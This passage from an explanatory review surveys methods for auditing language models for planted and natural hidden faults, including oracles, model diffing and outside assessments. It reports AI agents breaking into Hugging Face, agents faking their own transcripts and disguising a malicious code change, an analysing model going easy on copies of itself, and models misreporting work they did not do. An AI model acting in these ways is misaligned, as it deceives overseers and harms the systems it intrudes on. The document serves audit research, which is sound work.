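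They applied these tests to 80 of the models released with *Pando*, which use a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car. The models' chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and the naturalness of their reasoning to 46.7%. Researchers had trained these models to answer only "yes" or "no", and one model gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision.

*Pando*'s main result is that gradient-based attribution helps when a model doesn't explain itself. The experiment included this condition deliberately, but the lack of explanation may come partly from damage to the model. Gradients also helped when explanations were misleading, and that result is more relevant to real audits because a deployed chatbot will usually give an auditor some explanation, even if it is false.

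Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models with DPO to follow the same rules, which largely repaired the damage. The logit lens tended to become more useful on the models whose general abilities recovered most. The researchers then tested 19 of the organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found a correlation of 0.76 between a model's MMLU score and how well the logit lens recovered its planted behaviour. The correlation was 0.61 for chat quality and 0.58 for the naturalness of the model's reasoning.

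If the damage causes this pattern, a test on damaged models underestimates how well the logit lens works. A real model with its abilities intact might be easier to read in this respect, even though it lacks the traces of narrow training. The two distortions would then work in opposite directions, so an auditor couldn't correct for them by treating every result as too optimistic.

The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion. The 19 models share one base model and only three planted behaviours, so they are not really independent. Even if they were, the 95% interval around 0.76 would run from roughly 0.47 to 0.90. If the behaviour that was easiest to read also did the least damage, the correlation could appear even though repairing a model made no difference to the tool. Wang and colleagues themselves describe the relationship as correlational.

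In their medical models, whether steering helped depended on which bias was planted. They ran three audits on each of 163 models that showed a planted bias often enough. The auditor, Google's Gemma 4 31B, began with ten examples of the target giving biased answers and could use steering, SAE features or the Jacobian lens, a refined version of the logit lens. All three tools helped with the racial bias, but steering lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

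The relationship between a model's test scores and how much the Jacobian lens revealed about its bias also changed direction. The lens revealed more about the racial bias in models with better medical knowledge (correlation 0.49), but less about the gender bias in models with better chat quality (−0.40). So nobody can yet use an organism's test scores to calculate how much a tool's result on it overstates or understates the tool's value on a real model.

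Researchers can at least reduce the damage. Wang and colleagues found that DPO preserved medical knowledge better than training on the biased answers directly. They advise against mixing in chat data by default, since in all six comparisons it made the models' reasoning less natural. This conflicts with the advice of Minder and colleagues, who had activations rather than written reasoning in mind. Another option is to average the weights W of the original and the tuned model:

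W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_tuned

For one model with the age bias, setting q to 0.8 barely changed the rate of biased answers and brought the model's other abilities closer to normal. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak to count.

Two other recent papers also report such checks. The models in *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) kept nearly all their capabilities, according to the paper. Their preferences lost some coherence, but much less than those of earlier organisms. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that hides its knowledge of software vulnerabilities and scores close to its base model on general tests.

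### Comparing a model with an earlier version

The readable traces have a practical use, because an auditor who has both the original and the tuned model can look at what changed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this without access to activations. At each position in a set of ordinary web texts, they compare the scores that the two models give to every possible next token v:

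Δ(v) = score_tuned(v) − score_original(v)

They record the tokens whose scores rise most and count which ones come up most often. A model trained on cake documents might raise the score of "cake" slightly even in a text about tax law. The model would almost never write the word there, so ordinary conversation would not expose the change.

This method found more relevant tokens than the activation shift, and helped an auditing agent more, at every mixture of planted and unrelated data that Kocher and colleagues tried. In a model with many hidden biases, a single pass found words related to more than a third of them.

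A comparison can detect the planting instead of the behaviour. Kocher and colleagues took tokens from a model trained on false facts about cakes and computer code and sorted them into groups. One group was about baking and another about programming, but a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the invented training documents. An auditor could use these fragments to tell that someone had tampered with the model, but a fault that arose in ordinary training would not come with them.

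*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies two other comparisons to AuditBench. One subtracts the original model's weights from the tuned model's and keeps only the strongest direction of change. It did much better than earlier methods on models trained on invented documents, but hardly improved on the baseline for models trained on conversations. The other amplifies differences in next-token scores as the model writes. It matched the first method's performance and can work without the original model by using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

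Szablewski and colleagues also got their best results from comparisons, and warn that many frontier models have no natural reference model. This seems less of a problem for developers, who can keep a copy from each stage of training, than for outside auditors. But even a developer would face a much longer list of differences, most of them innocent, because ordinary training changes a model in thousands of intended ways between two stages. In a model organism, the planted behaviour is often most of what changed.

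### What a failure on planted faults means

A fair defence of planted behaviours is that no other large supply of faults with known answers exists. Researchers also did not intend the first model organisms to be realistic. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a proposal by Hubinger and colleagues to start with artificial cases and move gradually towards realistic ones, with less deliberate training for the fault.

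*Pando* argues that planted faults are still useful for ruling tools out, because a tool that can't help with a simple rule is unlikely to help in a real audit. Each of its 720 models follows a rule that uses at most four of ten clearly labelled fields, such as a car's colour or horsepower. When the models gave no explanations, relevance patching, a refined form of gradient attribution, raised the auditor's accuracy from 75.0% to 79.7%. SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement.

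Poor use of the tools does not seem to explain the weak results. An automated researcher spent about 25 hours on 78 attempts to improve the auditor and found only small gains over relevance patching. SAE scores were also no better than chance at identifying which fields belonged to the rule, so even a more skilful reader could have learned little from them.

The argument is sound if planted faults are easier than real ones in every respect that matters to the tool. That is doubtful for the logit lens, given the damage Wang and colleagues found in these models. It is also doubtful for the SAEs, which came from the unmodified Gemma model and may have had no feature for a rule added later. Even so, auditors should not trust a tool that fails on planted faults unless someone can explain why it would work better on a real model. Success on planted faults deserves more suspicion than failure, because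 narrow training is known to leave traces that can help a tool find a planted fault even if it could not find a natural one.

### Faults that nobody planted

Natural faults can also have known answers, if someone finds one and proves what caused it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) did this with OLMo 2. It compared the model before and after its preference training, which used 378,341 pairs of answers. It measured the direction in activation space from the old reply to the new one for each test prompt, and from the rejected answer to the preferred one for each training pair. Xiao and Aranguri then grouped prompts and training pairs whose directions matched, and inspected the groups.

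One group pointed to a fault that standard safety tests miss. The trained model was much more likely to fulfil a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction about format, such as a limit of 50 words. In some of the matching training pairs, the "preferred" answer fulfilled a harmful request and the rejected one refused. An automated grader had chosen the preferred answers, so nobody had planted these mistakes.

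To confirm the cause, Xiao and Aranguri changed 30,000 of the training pairs and retrained the model. Removing the pairs that best matched the fault cut harmful replies by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs cut harmful replies by 78%, to 1.7%.

This is probably the best evidence that activations can help people find a natural fault. It also fits the earlier pattern in which successful auditors knew a lot about the training, since the method needs both the preference data and an earlier copy of the model. But no control group of auditors looked for faults without the activation comparison. Someone might also have found the fault by reading the preference data or trying harmful requests with different endings.

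A different approach starts from a suspicion. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but update only a small random share p of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should need less training to show it everywhere. They measure

recovered share = score after training p of the weights / score after training all of them

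Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it did not run. Other researchers had found this natural fault with a large search over prompts. With 5% of the weights, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found. The method also distinguished a Gemma model, which tends to express distress in long conversations, from two models that do not.

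The auditor does not need to know what triggers the behaviour, which is an advantage over ordinary questioning. But the method can only confirm behaviours she has already thought of and has examples of. Kane and colleagues also did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

A better test would combine such natural faults with the control group that these studies lack. Researchers could have two groups of auditors question the OLMo model from before and after preference training, and give only one group the activation comparison. Some auditors should receive a model retrained on the corrected data, so that false alarms count against them. An agent would need to have finished training before the fault became public, or it might remember the answer.

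Testing one fault repeatedly gives little evidence about other faults, so the test would need dozens, from models of different sizes and stages of training. Developers could supply some by keeping copies of each released model and adding to the answer key whenever users or investigators confirm a new fault. Planted faults would still be useful for rare and dangerous behaviours such as sabotage, preferably with each behaviour planted in several ways and a check for damage to the model.

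Such an answer key would contain only the faults that somebody eventually found. The overlap between two independent audits gives a rough idea of how many remain. If one audit finds 12 real faults, another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, biologists' standard method for estimating animal populations gives a total of

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The audits found 16 different faults between them, so about four would remain undetected. This estimate is too low if both audits tend to miss the same faults, as two copies of one agent probably would. It would be more credible if one audit used white-box tools and the other used only conversation.

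## How people check automated auditors and written explanations

When an investigator agent reports a fault, a person still has to decide whether to believe it. Anyone reading a written explanation, whether an agent's report or an activation oracle's answer, is in much the same position as the quality testers, who had to approve or reject a dog classifier after seeing a few maps. Automation removes the human limit only if people judge these explanations better than they judged the classifiers.

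Written explanations are easier to read than heat maps but often harder to check. A saliency map is laid over the radiograph, so an engineer can see whether the bright patch covers a hospital tag. An oracle's sentence about an activation gives the reader nothing to check it against. The sentence may be false or too vague to test, and the reader can't tell if it leaves out something important.

### How often oracles are right

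Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, measured this on a task with exact answers. Each target model had learned to hint at one of 20 secret words without saying it. Four oracles tried to name the word from the targets' activations and were right on 17% to 65% of the samples.

An auditor could work with such rates if she knew which answers to trust. Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal for any of the four. One oracle's rating was 100 both when it correctly named the word "blue" and when it got the same word wrong. Its average rating was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

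Asking the same question repeatedly worked better. The researchers sampled 20 answers and used the share of the most common one as the confidence. This was 75% for the right answer about "blue" and 10% for the wrong one. Five secret words with known answers were enough to tune how much the samples varied.

Having the oracle score each of the 20 candidate words worked best, and more than doubled accuracy in some cases. When the oracle answers in free text, generic words such as "secret" compete with the right one. But listing 20 candidates that include the answer is already most of the auditor's task. She also needs known answers to set up the tool. One oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from one layer and 6% with activations from another, and she could not have told from its prose which layer to use.

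Bauer and colleagues tried a strict version of the same idea. They sampled ten answers to each question about a secret word and kept the result only if at least eight agreed. This raised the share of right answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions passed the filter. Out of 1,000 questions, an auditor would get 194 answers, about 183 of them right, instead of about 466 right answers mixed with 534 wrong ones. The filter is good for choosing leads but useless for clearing a model, because it returns nothing for most questions.

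Answers about a model's reasoning are harder to score than answers that name a secret word. Bauer and colleagues distinguish hallucination, where the oracle invents details, from vagueness, where its answer is too generic to be wrong. Training an oracle on better questions and answers made its claims more specific, which exposed more of its inventions. Their full recipe brought the score for avoiding hallucination to 84.6%, yet they say the improved oracles "still hallucinate frequently".

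Sometimes an oracle's written answers also contain less information than its probabilities. Oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions. On a test for flattery, the original oracle's answers were right half the time, no better than guessing, but its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" ranked the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. An auditor who read only the answers would have thought the tool was useless or, worse, been reassured by a "No".

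### Oracles that learn to leave something out

One might expect an oracle to read a model better after training on that model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They gave copies of an eight-billion-parameter model one of five secret words each and trained oracles on activations from the different copies. These are the results for the models that had learned only the secret-word task and gave clues freely:

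| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no secret | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

A simple classifier could still recover the word from the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle. The oracle failed when turning those activations into an answer. Every oracle did worse on models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret, and the differences were smaller for those models.

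This is a small experiment with artificial secrets, but the failure would be very hard to notice in an audit because the auditor would see a fluent answer about something else. Sampling the same oracle 20 times might not help, since all 20 answers could share the blind spot. The problem may be especially likely with natural faults, because the model that supplies the oracle's training activations will usually have the fault already.

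### An investigation with a thousand pages of analysis

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outside researchers learned about the break-in during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Because they were auditing after the fact, the researchers already knew that something had gone wrong, but they had to find out how the agents had reasoned and what else the agents had done.

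The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. A person reading 20,000 tokens an hour, the speed given earlier for Petri transcripts, would need 100 hours to read one transcript of two million tokens. The investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid safety researchers, that would pay for about 2,700 hours of reading, enough for about 27 transcripts of that length.

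Wijk and colleagues write that the volume meant they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". These agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote well over a thousand pages. Their reports were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The researchers tried to spot-check the reports, but excerpts from the transcripts made little sense without a lot of context. In practice, the researchers deferred substantially to the agents.

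The researchers did catch some errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two datasets. An early search for deception missed that some of the agents under investigation had faked entries in their own transcripts. Follow-up analysis uncovered this, and a dedicated search then led to at least 96 such transcripts. Automation had moved the bottleneck from reading transcripts to reading reports, and the researchers had no time to use much of the analysis from three of their 12 searches over the full set of transcripts.

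Wijk and colleagues say that agents "are often unreliable and show poor judgment" in this kind of work, and that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Mother Jones, an American magazine, quotes the report as saying, more strongly, that the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". No human team analysed the same transcripts, so the comparison is expert opinion rather than a measurement. The researchers also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without the agents.

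A more awkward problem is that about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that was investigating them. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given an innocent description of a malicious change to someone else's code, and the analysis did not clearly say that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and objected that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, partly because other agents had approved the change. The researchers did not notice either analysis agent lying, but they are not confident that they would have detected a lie.

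This looks much like the older problem of people faced with plausible explanations, although these readers were more suspicious than the survey participants and published their doubts. They also lacked the expert auditor's main advantage, the ability to question the model, because OpenAI had blocked access to the one behind most of the agents. They describe no use of SAEs, oracles or other tools that read activations.

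### What outside assessors may inspect

Six days is short for such an audit. According to the news site The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The agreement with OpenAI excluded that question from the Hugging Face investigation, although information about training helped in several of the more successful audits of language models.

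OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to give outsiders more access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic says its "embedded evaluators" will have access comparable to an employee's, including the ability to observe training and speak with staff. The first evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators opposed this kind of tie in an open letter. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled.

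OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Depending on the assessment, they may see model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, and talk to the people responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Two of the assessors have described their part, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

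| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control in training, tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks on site |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
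| Goodfire | Models during training, using interpretability tools | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Goodfire, which made the SAE used in the reward-model replication, is the clearest example of interpretability in these plans. Mother Jones quotes Goodfire's aims as monitoring training runs, debugging undesired behaviour and improving alignment. This work could produce good examples of tools being used on a real model, but without a control group it would not be evidence of uplift.

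Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for technical, security or commercial reasons and will choose which staff Apollo may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not neutral. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger introduced earlier as thezvi, welcomes the assessments but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of its report should be able to tell areas where it found nothing from areas it could not examine.

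In an earlier pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. The public received a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact. With this kind of access, outsiders can find real problems, but everyone else must still trust a written account.

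### Claims that a reviewer can rerun

A reviewer needs to trust the agent less if its report consists of experiments. The claim "the chatbot is biased towards Anthropic" is hard to assess, but a reviewer needs only two sets of prompts to check that "changing the employer's name from Anthropic to another company lowers the share of positive reviews from 90% to 20%". CHIVE's claims already have roughly this form.

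The reviewer need not rerun everything. If she picks n claims at random and all of them hold up, she can be 95% confident that the share of false claims in the whole report is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 claims, this upper limit is about 9.5%, so up to 13 entries could still be false in a report with 139, like the one by the 2025 investigator. The person checking the report must choose the sample herself, because an agent that picks its own evidence can report only the favourable results, as Anthropic has caught Claude doing.

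Wijk and colleagues checked one piece of their agents' work this way. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the agents helped build a method for estimating them. The researchers hid about 139,000 known times one by one and compared each with its estimate. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions. The researchers could see that the method mostly worked without having to follow the agents' explanation of it.

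Much of an investigation is hard to check this way. The researchers could not use a hidden number to confirm why the agents had joined the attack, and they could not rerun the main model to test an explanation. A rerun also tests only what the report claims, so it cannot reveal a fault the agent overlooked.

### Measuring what an auditor misses

Developers could measure how often an automated auditor misses problems by planting faults in the material it examines. Suppose they hide 20 altered transcripts in a large collection and the auditor finds 15 (invented numbers), a miss rate of 25%. If it also reports 30 real problems that reviewers confirm, the estimated total is 30 / 0.75 = 40 real problems, so about ten remain undetected. With only 20 planted transcripts, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 49%. With 100 planted and 25 missed, it narrows to between 17% and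 35%.

The Hugging Face investigation is a rough real-world example. To check how complete their early set of transcripts was, Wijk and colleagues had an agent search it to find who had written randomly chosen messages. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent found who wrote three of them. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found who wrote six. The agent had therefore missed at least half of those it could have found, although 15 messages are too few for a reliable rate. The researchers still concluded correctly that most of the relevant transcripts were missing, and OpenAI later gave them a much fuller set.

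An agent that misses half of the planted cases should not be the only one to examine a model. It probably misses an even larger share of natural faults, since these may be harder to find.

A developer could use the same method to test the people who read the reports, by inserting false findings into an agent's report and counting how many the reviewers reject. No published study seems to have done this with audit reports, so nobody knows how often people catch an agent's mistakes. The closest evidence comes from the five reviewers who assessed pairs of white-box and black-box reports, but they had two reports to compare, and the reader of an audit normally has one.

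### A second auditor

Another safeguard is to have a second agent audit the same model. If each agent misses a given fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss it is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

With p = 0.3, the chance that both agents miss a fault is 9% if they fail independently, 19.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 30% if they always miss the same faults. For two copies of one model, the chance is probably towards the high end of this range. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both opinions on the disguised code change, and the second was even more lenient than the first.

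The oracle experiment by Bersia and Gaintseva suggests how much a differently trained reader can add. The oracle that had learned from a model with the same secret named the word 35% of the time, compared with 94% for the one that had learned from the original model. An auditor with both oracles would see where they disagreed, even if she didn't know which was right. She would then need to run an experiment or read the evidence herself, but only for the disputed cases.

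For an incident like the one at Hugging Face, a properly independent second agent would have to run on another company's model, so OpenAI would have to let a competitor's system process its unredacted transcripts. CNA notes that AI companies already worry that evaluators working inside the companies could take proprietary information to rivals.
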